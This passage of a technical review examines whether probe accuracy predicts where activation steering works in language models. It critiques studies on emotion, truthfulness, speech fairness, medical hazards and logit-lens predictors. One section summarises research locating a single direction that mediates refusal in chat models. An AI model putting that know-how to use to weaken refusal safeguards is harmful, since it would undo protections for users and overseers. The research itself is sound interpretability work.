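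Researchers still choose heads by probe accuracy. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) trains separate probes for style and truth on every head and steers the top heads for each. The two sets overlap, so the method has to separate style from truth within the shared heads. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) offers some evidence that truthfulness rankings reflect a real difference in what heads do. In a model that answers questions about images, the three top-ranked heads attended to the parts of the image that the question was about, while the three lowest-ranked heads attended mostly to fixed positions, whatever the question. This may explain why truthfulness is easy to read from the top heads. The comparison doesn't show that the top heads are better places to steer than typical heads, because it includes only the highest- and lowest-ranked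 heads.

Ranking heads by probe accuracy on TruthfulQA may also not rank them for truthfulness in general. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets. Linear probes averaged 54.4% accuracy and difference-of-means probes 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe can evidently score well on TruthfulQA by using features that have little to do with truth in other datasets.

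Steering has similarly mixed effects outside TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues found that ITI raised LLaMA-7B's scores on three general question-answering tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points without any new tuning. Yin and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that ITI lowered its scores by 2.3 to 3.8 points. When they instead trained offsets on TruthfulQA at their own selection of heads, all three scores were slightly higher than the unsteered model's.

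## Probe accuracy and steering effect compared layer by layer

Inference-time intervention steers individual attention heads, but many steering methods add one vector to the residual stream after a whole layer. That leaves only a few dozen places to intervene, so researchers can test every layer for how well a probe reads a concept and how much the same intervention changes the output. Several studies from 2026 did this, and in most of them probe accuracy and steering effect peak at different layers. How much steering effect a researcher loses by choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate varies widely.

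### Separate peaks in three multimodal models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the two curves in three open models that process text, audio and images in a single residual stream. They collected 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 images for each of five emotions and trained linear probes to recognise the emotion at every layer. For steering, they computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer and removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most. They scaled what remained to a unit vector $v$ and added it in proportion to the activation's own length:

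$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, v$$

With $\alpha = 0.12$, the push is 12% of the activation's length at every layer, so layers can be compared even though their activations differ in size. A separate classifier then rated the generated text, and the steering effect is the rise in the probability it assigned to the target emotion.

| Model | Layers | Most accurate probe | Strongest steering | Distance | Correlation of the curves |
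|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | +.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | +.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | +.36 |

(Layers count from 0. The numbers in brackets are relative depths, the layer's number divided by that of the last layer.)

In Qwen, steering did almost nothing at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. It raised the probability of joy most at layer 18 (by 0.194), anger at layer 17 (by 0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (by 0.040). Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a mistake. They recommend layers between about half and three quarters of the way through the model, a range they call an architectural invariant.

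The probe curve for Qwen shows how well, on average, probes trained on recordings or images recognised emotions in text. Their accuracy was about 56% at best, compared with 20% for guessing. Someone who wanted to steer text would normally train and test a probe on text, and that probe's accuracy may peak at another layer.

### The 26-fold gap

The paper's headline result is that steering in the recommended range works 26 times as well as steering at the layer with the best probe. This result comes from a separate test with 30 prompts on Qwen.

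| Layers steered | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +.549 | +.393 to +.693 | −.098 |
| 18 only | +.152 | −.004 to +.313 | −.067 |
| 27 only | +.021 | −.078 to +.128 | +.019 |

The factor of 26 is .549 divided by .021, so it compares the effect of four pushes with the effect of one. With one push in each case, the ratio is about 7, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Neither ratio is reliable, because the effect at layer 27 can't be distinguished from zero, and dividing by a number that close to zero can give almost any result.

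Wang and colleagues say that position accounts for most of the gap, but this is true only if the gap is measured as a ratio. Steering layer 18 instead of layer 27 raises the probability of joy by 13 points, and steering three more layers as well raises it by another 40. A fair test of position would also steer four late layers, which their comparison doesn't do. The number of layers can matter by itself. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering with probe weights at layer 9, where probes for all the studied topics were close to their best. The effect was visible at that layer but faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, whereas the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output.

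Before extending the sweep to the other models, Wang and colleagues decided that reading and steering would count as separate if the two curves correlated below 0.30 or peaked at least five layers apart. All three correlations were higher than 0.30, so the claim of separation depends on the distance between peaks. That criterion is easy to meet, since two layers drawn at random are at least five apart 70% of the time in a 28-layer model and 77% of the time in a 36-layer model. Probe accuracy and steering effect peaked at different layers in all three models, which refutes the idea that the two peaks always coincide but doesn't show that reading and steering systematically occupy different parts of a model.

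The evidence for a fixed steering range is even weaker. The three steering peaks span about a quarter of the models' depth, and three depths drawn at random would lie that close together about one time in six. One of the peaks, in MiniCPM, may also be noise, because steering that model had no clear effect. When Wang and colleagues steered it towards joy at four layers, the probability of joy rose by only .022, with an interval from −.064 to +.122.

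The joy effect is real, at least in Qwen. Independent scoring by GPT-5.5 on 150 prompts also showed a clear increase (.246, against −.007 for a random direction). The increases for sadness and anger were only about .02, so the study's evidence on steering emotions mostly concerns joy.

### Timing and the two-factor formula

Wang and colleagues explain the gap in Qwen with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highest there. Over 90 runs, the word for the target emotion first entered the top 50 tokens at a median of layer 23. Before that layer, the word typically ranked in the tens of thousands, and at layer 23 it jumped to first or second.

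They report that steering works best at layer 19 and that the probe first reaches 95% of its highest accuracy at layer 20. In their view, steering works best when the emotion is already well represented but not yet tied to a particular word. By layer 27, the choice of word has largely been made, so it is too late to steer.

This order of events is plausible, but it depends on small differences. One hypothesis they fixed in advance required the steering peak to lie within four layers of the jump. The peak at layer 19 is exactly four layers away. If they had used joy's own peak, at layer 18, the hypothesis would have failed.

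The probe's early plateau also weakens the main claim. If the probe is within 5% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, choosing the first layer within that margin would have selected the steering peak in the table above. The seven-layer gap in Qwen therefore depends on choosing the layer with the exact maximum, even though accuracy had almost stopped rising before then. The same rule wouldn't help in MiniCPM, where probe accuracy peaks nine layers before the steering effect does.

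To predict the best layer, Wang and colleagues multiply a reading factor by a factor for the layers that remain:

$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

Here $\text{probe}(L)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $L$, and $L_{\max}$ is the last layer. A layer scores zero if the probe's accuracy there is below $\theta$ or if at most $\tau$ layers come after it.

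The choice of $\theta$ can change which layer the formula predicts is best for steering. In the invented five-layer model from the start of this reference, probe accuracies were .70, .85, .92, .94 and .95, and steering worked best at layer 3. With $\theta = .80$ and $\tau = 0$, the five scores are 0, .15, .24, .14 and 0, so the formula correctly predicts layer 3. With $\theta$ lowered to .70, the scores are 0, .45, .44, .24 and 0, and the prediction moves to layer 2.

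Wang and colleagues searched for the best $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately in each model, which gave them two adjustable numbers to match one peak. In Qwen, the formula correctly predicted layer 20. Its threshold of .54 is just below the probe's highest accuracy, so it excludes every layer at which the probe is still clearly improving. In Phi-4, the formula predicted layer 16, one layer too late. There $\tau$ is 14, which sets the score to zero from layer 17 onwards and so strongly influences where the peak falls.

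In MiniCPM, the formula predicted a steering peak at layer 10, nine layers away from the measured peak. No other setting could have fixed this, because the formula can never place the steering peak after the layer where the probe is most accurate. Beyond that layer, the first factor can't exceed its value there and the second factor keeps shrinking. Wang and colleagues suggest that each model has a minimum depth before which steering doesn't work. Including this in the formula would require a third factor, and a convincing test would fix all the factors on some models and then predict the peaks of others.

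### Flat probe curves

A probe can only rank layers if its accuracy differs between them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured probe accuracy and steering effect at ten depths in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They scored probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

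The steering direction was the difference of means. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the model's log-probability of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the most probable false answer. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the opening of a restaurant or shop review. These are the results for LLaMA.

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
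|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .886 | −.016 | .915 | .071 |
| 8 | .931 | .309 | .957 | .228 |
| 10 | .946 | **.455** | .971 | .300 |
| 12 | .958 | .427 | .979 | .457 |
| 14 | **.960** | .333 | **.980** | .849 |
| 16 | .959 | .194 | .977 | 1.109 |
| 18 | .952 | .117 | .974 | 1.065 |
| 20 | .948 | .065 | .970 | 1.097 |
| 24 | .939 | .041 | .963 | .974 |
| 28 | .937 | .011 | .964 | **1.135** |

(The highest value in each column is in bold.)

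From layer 12 onwards, the AUROC for truthfulness varies by only .023, while the steering effect falls from .427 to .011. The contrast is even sharper in Gemma, where the AUROC changes from .968 to .964 between layers 21 and 27 while the steering effect drops from .561 to .046. Across all models and concepts, the AUROC varies by at most .04 from three eighths of the model's depth onwards.

In LLaMA, steering works best for truthfulness about a third of the way through the model and for sentiment near the end, although probes for both are most accurate at layer 14. This counts against a single steering range for every concept. The late peak for sentiment may partly reflect how the effect was measured, since steering close to the output can directly raise the probability of words such as "great". Wang and colleagues instead used a classifier to rate whole passages of generated text, and raising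 the probability of a few words might affect those ratings less.

A probe can still be useful when its curve is flat, though the choice of layer is uncertain. The next table shows what a researcher would have gained in all three models by steering at the layer with the highest AUROC. It gives that layer's steering effect as a share of the best layer's effect, alongside the averages over all ten layers and over the seven deepest, where the probe curve is flat.

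| Model and concept | Best probe | Best steering | Share at best probe | Average, all ten | Average, seven deepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, truthfulness | 14 | 10 | 73% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 16 | 14 | 94% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 24 | 21 | 68% | 33% | 37% |
| LLaMA, sentiment | 14 | 28 | 75% | 64% | 84% |
| Qwen, sentiment | 18 | 28 | 77% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemma, sentiment | 21 | 24 | 76% | 56% | 75% |

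Choosing the layer by probe accuracy would have achieved 68 to 94% of the best layer's steering effect, more than an average layer in all six cases. For truthfulness, the chosen layer also did much better than an average layer in the deeper part of the model. For sentiment, it had little or no advantage over those deeper layers, so the probe helped mainly by ruling out the earliest ones.

Some of these shares could easily have been different. For sentiment in Qwen, layers 16 and 18 have the same AUROC to three decimals, and picking layer 16 would have recovered only 49%. The push is also the same size relative to the activation at every layer, but the side effects can differ because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate side-effect limit for each layer. Even so, the losses are far smaller than the one Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Omni, where the best probe was at the last layer.

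### Speech recognisers

The relation between the two curves can also differ between attributes. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text and make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes to predict a speaker's sex, age or accent at each layer. They then steered recordings of a group with many errors towards a group with fewer and measured the change in the share of words the recogniser got wrong.

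For sex in the Whisper model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was almost exactly zero with difference-of-means vectors. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. With the probe's own vectors, the correlation was −.29, which could easily be chance (p = .16). For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was +.64 with difference-of-means vectors on one set of recordings. The peaks there were only one layer apart, at 13 and 12, so a probe would have been a good guide to where to steer. With probe vectors on another set of recordings, the correlation was +.51.

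These correlations all concern very small benefits. When Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 selected settings, no group's error rate fell by more than 0.7 percentage points, and only nine of the reductions were clearly different from zero. Noise in such small effects pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation for Whisper may be stronger than the measured one. Whisper's error rates also differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, which left little to correct, whereas HuBERT's differed by 9.9 points between teenagers and people in their forties. The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because the age gap in the recordings that gave +.51 was just 0.6 points.

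The same experiments show why one shouldn't judge a steering vector by its effect on a probe. In a third recogniser, Wav2Vec2, one vector was meant to make male voices resemble female ones. It raised the share of male voices that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%, but the recogniser's error rate only rose from 36.8% to 36.9%. By the last layer the share had fallen back to about 40%, so the later layers had undone much of the change.

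### The best direction within a layer

A probe result gives a researcher a direction as well as a layer. Sadeghi and Becker designed most of their study to test whether, within a single layer, the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for steering it.

Whether a direction that separates two classes well also steers well depends on how activations vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and that within a class the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, and along it the class means are 0.63 standard deviations apart. The best linear probe, the Fisher discriminant, divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are 1/9 and 1, and along it the means are 1.05 standard deviations apart. It separates the classes better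 because it gives the noisier coordinate little weight. But adding this direction to an activation barely changes the first coordinate, even though the class means differ as much in that coordinate as in the second.

Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous series of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared all directions at the same size of side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. Without this control, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

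At a layer about 44% of the way through each model, the best probe directions had an AUROC of .96 to .98, compared with .60 to .89 for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe direction was. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them was 27 to 56% stronger than the difference of means. That advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, but the best directions for probing and steering still differed.

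Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at all ten depths. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering hardly worked. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding in LLaMA-7B, but covers more models and holds the side effect constant. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probe directions from a formula instead of training them, so the exact percentages may not apply to trained probes.

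### Whether the layer or the direction is at fault

When steering fails at a layer where a probe is accurate, the cause may be either the layer or the steering vector. Wang and Veitch found the same ambiguity with attention heads. A layer sweep changes both at once because it computes a new vector at every layer.

Wang and colleagues' random-direction controls can't rule out the quality of the direction as an explanation, although the paper says they do. At layer 27 of Qwen, the joy vector worked no better than a random one. We would expect this if the layer doesn't respond to any vector, but also if the joy vector computed there is bad. Adding the successful vector from layer 18 at layer 27, or training a new vector at each layer, could separate the two explanations.

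In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the difference of means had an effect of .121 at layer 20 of Qwen, well past the steering peak for truthfulness, compared with .600 at layer 14. A better direction from their series increased the effect at layer 20 by a factor of 2.4, to roughly .29. In this case a poor direction explains part of the loss, but the effect is still only about half of that at layer 14. The remaining loss could be due to the layer, or to the lack of a good enough direction in the series.

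The AUROC curves also describe the best probe at each layer, while the steering used the difference of means, which separates the classes less well. A probe can therefore classify well at a layer where the steering vector is poor. Measuring how well the steering vector itself separates the classes may be a better way to choose layers. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that steering at the layer with the highest discriminability index (the distance between the class means along the steering direction, divided by their pooled standard deviation) achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer.

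None of these sweeps trained a separate vector for each layer, so a weak steering effect at a layer where probes are accurate shows only that the usual vector doesn't work there.

### States that probes read but steering did not correct

Changing the layer can help only if steering works at some layer. In two studies of medical questions, a probe could read a state, but steering failed to correct most of the model's mistakes.

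Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described an urgent hazard. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). Probes on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases at all 28 layers, with an AUROC ranging from .954 at layer 3 to .982 at layer 23. Basu and colleagues then steered at layer 23 with a vector equal to the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At low strength, the vector corrected 5 of the 79 misses and made the model miss 5 of the 65 hazards it had detected, while a random direction corrected 7 misses. At ten times that strength, the vector corrected 19 misses and caused 4 new ones.

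The paper describes the difference between 98% and 45% as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. Part of the probe's 98% may come from differences in who wrote the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A classifier that detected only who wrote the text would reach an AUROC of about .83. The probe evidently detected more than authorship, but its score overstates how clearly the activations represent medical danger.

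The steering vector also differed from the direction the probe had read. It separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of .814, and its cosine similarity with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases was only .50. The researchers had trained the probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt but steered only the last token. Probe accuracy varied little across layers, so scoring highest was a weak reason for choosing layer 23. The result is a fair test of a method that many people would follow, but it can't show whether another layer or vector would have corrected more errors.

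Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried many more variants. Liu studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answers a medical exam question correctly but goes wrong in a particular long chain of reasoning, and called this pattern overthinking. A probe distinguished overthinking from other kinds of failure with 71.6% accuracy, a modest result given that always guessing the more common class gives 66.7%. (The abstract calls 71.6% the balanced accuracy, but the results section gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.) A second probe separated overthinking from correct reasoning more clearly, with 81.5% accuracy at layer 17.

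Liu steered the model in 29 configurations, mostly at or around the layers where probes were most accurate, and tested them on 1,273 questions. The configurations differed in strength, number of layers and method of computing the vector, and some used several directions at once. None reliably improved accuracy. The standard version changed it by −0.2 percentage points (interval −2.8 to +2.4). In the runs Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers, so it was not simply too weak to matter. The same code also increased refusals when Liu used it with a refusal vector.

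A test of a single configuration had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points. Liu argues that if gains of that size were real, the chance of seeing all 29 results near zero would be below $10^{-15}$. This calculation treats the configurations as independent, but they share a model and a set of questions, so the true probability must be much higher. Nine more configurations in Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 5 to 18, also changed accuracy by less than one point.

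The steering direction is a better candidate than the layer for explaining these results. The layer is an unlikely cause because the probe peaks in Llama lie about halfway through the model, within the range that Wang and colleagues recommend. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincided with a general direction from incorrect to correct answers, and steering along that general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had no such effect. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation the model needs for the task, but also accepts that the direction may be necessary for correct reasoning.

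A small trained network, which computes a different correction for each activation, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It made 140 wrong answers right and 104 right answers wrong. This suggests that using fixed vectors was part of the problem, although the gain is small and Liu presents it as preliminary. The probes were more useful for deciding when to trust the model. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that a correctness probe rated highest, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

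### Larger models

Few of the comparisons above involve a model with more than 10 billion parameters. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) includes steering tests on Qwen3-14B (layers 20 and 32 of 40) and QwQ-32B (layers 32 and 50 of 64), but two layers per model are too few to show where the steering effect peaks.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from these vectors the main directions along which activations vary on neutral text. For most analyses, they used the vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through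 the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the same emotion vectors as probes and for steering. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then measured how strongly each vector was active in the middle layers while the model processed an activity's name. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at +.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −.74. Adding the "blissful" vector at the same layers raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303.

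Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's reading result and its steering effect was .85. This is much higher than any of the layer-by-layer correlations in the smaller models, but it compares emotions rather than layers. The emotions whose activity best predicted the model's choices also tended to change those choices most when steered. A researcher could use this result to decide which vector to add, but not where to add it, because every emotion was read and steered at the same layers.

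## Other measurements for choosing where to steer

A researcher can also choose the layer with a sweep, by steering at each layer in turn and comparing the results. Probe accuracy, or any other predictor, is only useful if it can be used to find a layer nearly as good as the sweep's best with less work.

### Trying every layer

In a validation sweep, researchers compute a steering vector at each layer from training examples, then try each vector at several strengths on a separate validation set. They keep the layer and strength with the best result and measure that combination again on a test set, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

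In the influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To get candidate directions, they subtracted the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions. They scored each candidate by its effect on refusal, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, and rejected those that changed the model's other behaviour too much. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words that refusals begin with.

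The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the models. Even within the Llama 2 family, the depth was 44% in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 26% in the 70B model, so no single relative depth would have matched all of these layers. They ranked the directions by the effect of removing them at every layer at once, and required only a minimum effect from adding a direction at its own layer. The selected layers are therefore good places to compute the direction, but not necessarily the best places to add it.

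The procedure took only about an hour for the largest models because the researchers estimated refusal from the probabilities of an answer's first token instead of generating whole answers. Behaviours that only show in longer answers take more computation to measure. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a full sweep covers 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. With 32 validation prompts, that makes 3,520 answers for a second model to grade.

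Starting with a coarse search reduces the number of runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a sweep that tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tests the nine layers around the best one at eight strengths between −2 and +2. For a 32-layer model, this takes 136 runs, compared with 256 to test every layer at all eight strengths. The coarse search could miss a layer that responds only to higher strengths.

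### Reading the answer with the logit lens

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a predictor that needs neither training nor steering. It uses the logit lens to check, at each layer, whether the model's output matrix would already produce the right answer:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

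For prompt $i$, $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $t_i$ is the correct next token. LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix $W_U$. The bracket equals 1 if the correct token gets the highest score in the whole vocabulary and 0 otherwise, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts the model would answer correctly if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

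The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," (Thursday) and "The opposite of hot is" (cold). $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero in every family up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For steering, Billa picked one target answer per family, such as "November", and computed the difference of means between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then added this vector to the other prompts, one layer at a time, and measured how much it raised the probability of the target.

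| Family | Best layer | Layer with highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Always layer 24 | Layer with best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | .350 | .350 | .350 | .004 |
| Word forms and opposites | .244 | .243 | .243 | |
| Analogies | .149 | .149 | .149 | |
| Arithmetic | .130 | .130 | .120 | .113 |
| Geography | .084 | .084 | .066 | .034 |

(Values are increases in the target's probability. Layers count from 0, so layer 24 is the second-to-last. The $A_{\text{lin}}$ column leaves out the last layer.)

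In four of the five families, steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ worked as well or nearly as well as steering at the best layer, whether or not the last layer was a candidate. In the fifth, geography, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is highest at the last layer, where steering had only 0.1% of the best effect. Excluding the last layer fixes this, but a fair test would adopt that rule before looking at the results.

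The table also shows that choosing a good layer requires little knowledge of the concept. Always steering at layer 24 does exactly as well as $A_{\text{lin}}$ in three families, and reaches 92% of the best effect in arithmetic and 79% in geography.

### How much of the prediction is depth

Within each family, $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect had a rank correlation of .72 to .87 across the layers. But both rise towards the end of the model, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation fell from .78 to .51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant (.37, p = .067). The control is incomplete because it removes only a straight-line trend, whereas $A_{\text{lin}}$ stays at zero for most of the model and then jumps.

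Perturbation sensitivity, another measurement in the same paper, adds to this doubt. It is how much a small random push at a layer changes the model's final scores, and it doesn't depend on the right answer or the steering vector. Yet its rank correlation with the steering effect ranged from −.73 to −.99, and in three of the five families it was stronger than $A_{\text{lin}}$'s. A good correlation across layers is therefore weak evidence that a predictor measures anything specific to the concept.

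Some of the steering vectors are based on very few examples. The target answer occurred in 74 arithmetic prompts and 56 geography prompts, but in only 10 sequences, 4 word forms and 3 analogies. Replications in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B covered the three prompt families with at least ten examples, and the correlations ranged from .66 to .93.

### Why a trained probe did worse

Billa also trained an ordinary linear probe at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer in all five families, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate gave 1% of the best effect for sequences, 40% for geography and 87% for arithmetic. Billa's explanation is that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some direction separates almost any two groups, whether or not the model's output depends on that direction.

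The probe's task may also have been too easy because its classes were imbalanced. The paper's description suggests that the probe had to separate the target answer from all the others. If so, a classifier could ignore the activations, always choose "other", and be right 97.7% of the time, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. A score that corrects for this imbalance might have varied more between layers.

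$A_{\text{lin}}$ reads activations through the model's own output matrix instead of a trained direction, and Billa gives an argument for why this should predict steering. Let $C$ stand for the final rescaling followed by the output matrix. If $C$ is roughly linear, adding a vector $d$ changes the scores by about $C(d)$:

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d)$$

Steering then raises the target's probability if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. At the best layer for the vector for odd and even numbers, the logit lens read the right answer for 27% of the prompts, but $C(d)$ ranked the word "odd" below 13,000th place in the vocabulary, and steering had almost no effect.

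This argument covers only the direct path from the steered layer to the output, not what the layers in between do with the vector, so it should hold best near the end of the model, where the vectors worked. Across concepts, $A_{\text{lin}}$ correlated more strongly with the effect than $C(d)$ did (.86 to .90, against .73 to .84), although the argument implies that $C(d)$ should be the better predictor. Billa suggests that $A_{\text{lin}}$ captures more of how the output space organises the concept.

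Results from the tuned lens support the argument better. The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer, which makes intermediate activations easier to read. In Gemma-2-2B, it identified the best layer for geography, but the layers selected with it recovered 88% of the best effect for word forms, 47% for sequences, 8% for analogies and less than 0% for arithmetic. The steering vector doesn't pass through the correction, so a lens that makes the concept easier to read can still be worse for finding where the vector works.

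### Which concepts can be steered

Billa also used the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer to predict whether a concept could be steered at all. The prompts for this test came in 24 matched families with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. The rank correlation between the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the largest steering effect was .86 to .91 in five models. It had been .18 across the original, unmatched families.

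Concepts that the logit lens can't read anywhere have both $A_{\text{lin}}$ and steering effects near zero, which raises the correlation without helping anyone choose among the readable concepts. When Billa kept only families with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above .1, the correlation fell to about .5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between .84 and .93 in two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these correlations is based on 9 to 14 families. $A_{\text{lin}}$ is therefore good for ruling out concepts that steer poorly, at least for simple completions, and in some models it also ranks the rest. It doesn't show which layer to steer at, because it compares concepts by each one's best result.

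The methods above require a single correct token, but no single token represents sycophancy or refusal. In a demonstration on refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa replaced $A_{\text{lin}}$ with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure had a correlation of .945 with the steering effect, although Billa steered only eight layers. The discriminability index is a similar measure that can be used for any behaviour with contrasting examples.

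### The discriminability index

To compute the discriminability index, written $d'$, researchers project every training activation onto the line through the two class means, which is also the direction they will add. Each activation becomes a single number, and they calculate $d'$ from these numbers:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the projected activations with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. Suppose that at one layer three examples with the behaviour project to 4, 5 and 6, and three without it to 1, 2 and 3. The means are 5 and 2 and both variances are 1, so $d' = 3$. At another layer the values are 2, 5 and 8 with the behaviour and −1, 2 and 5 without it. The means are still 5 and 2, but both variances are 9, so $d' = 1$. The steering vector has the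 same length at both layers, but the classes overlap only at the second.

The activations are already available from computing the steering vector, so $d'$ costs almost nothing extra.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used it in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* to explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. Steering lowered the probability of the desired answer on roughly a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

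Datasets with a high $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer of these reversals, as did datasets with high direction agreement. To measure agreement, Braun and colleagues took the difference between the two activations for each question and computed its cosine similarity with the average difference, which is the steering vector. If the individual differences point in many directions, the average describes few of them well. Braun's longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also reports that both measurements predict steering success across the 36 datasets.

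These studies predict which behaviours can be steered, but not where to steer them. Braun and colleagues steered only at layer 13. A behaviour with a high $d'$ at that layer might respond better to steering at layer 18, even if its $d'$ is lower there.

### Choosing layers by d′

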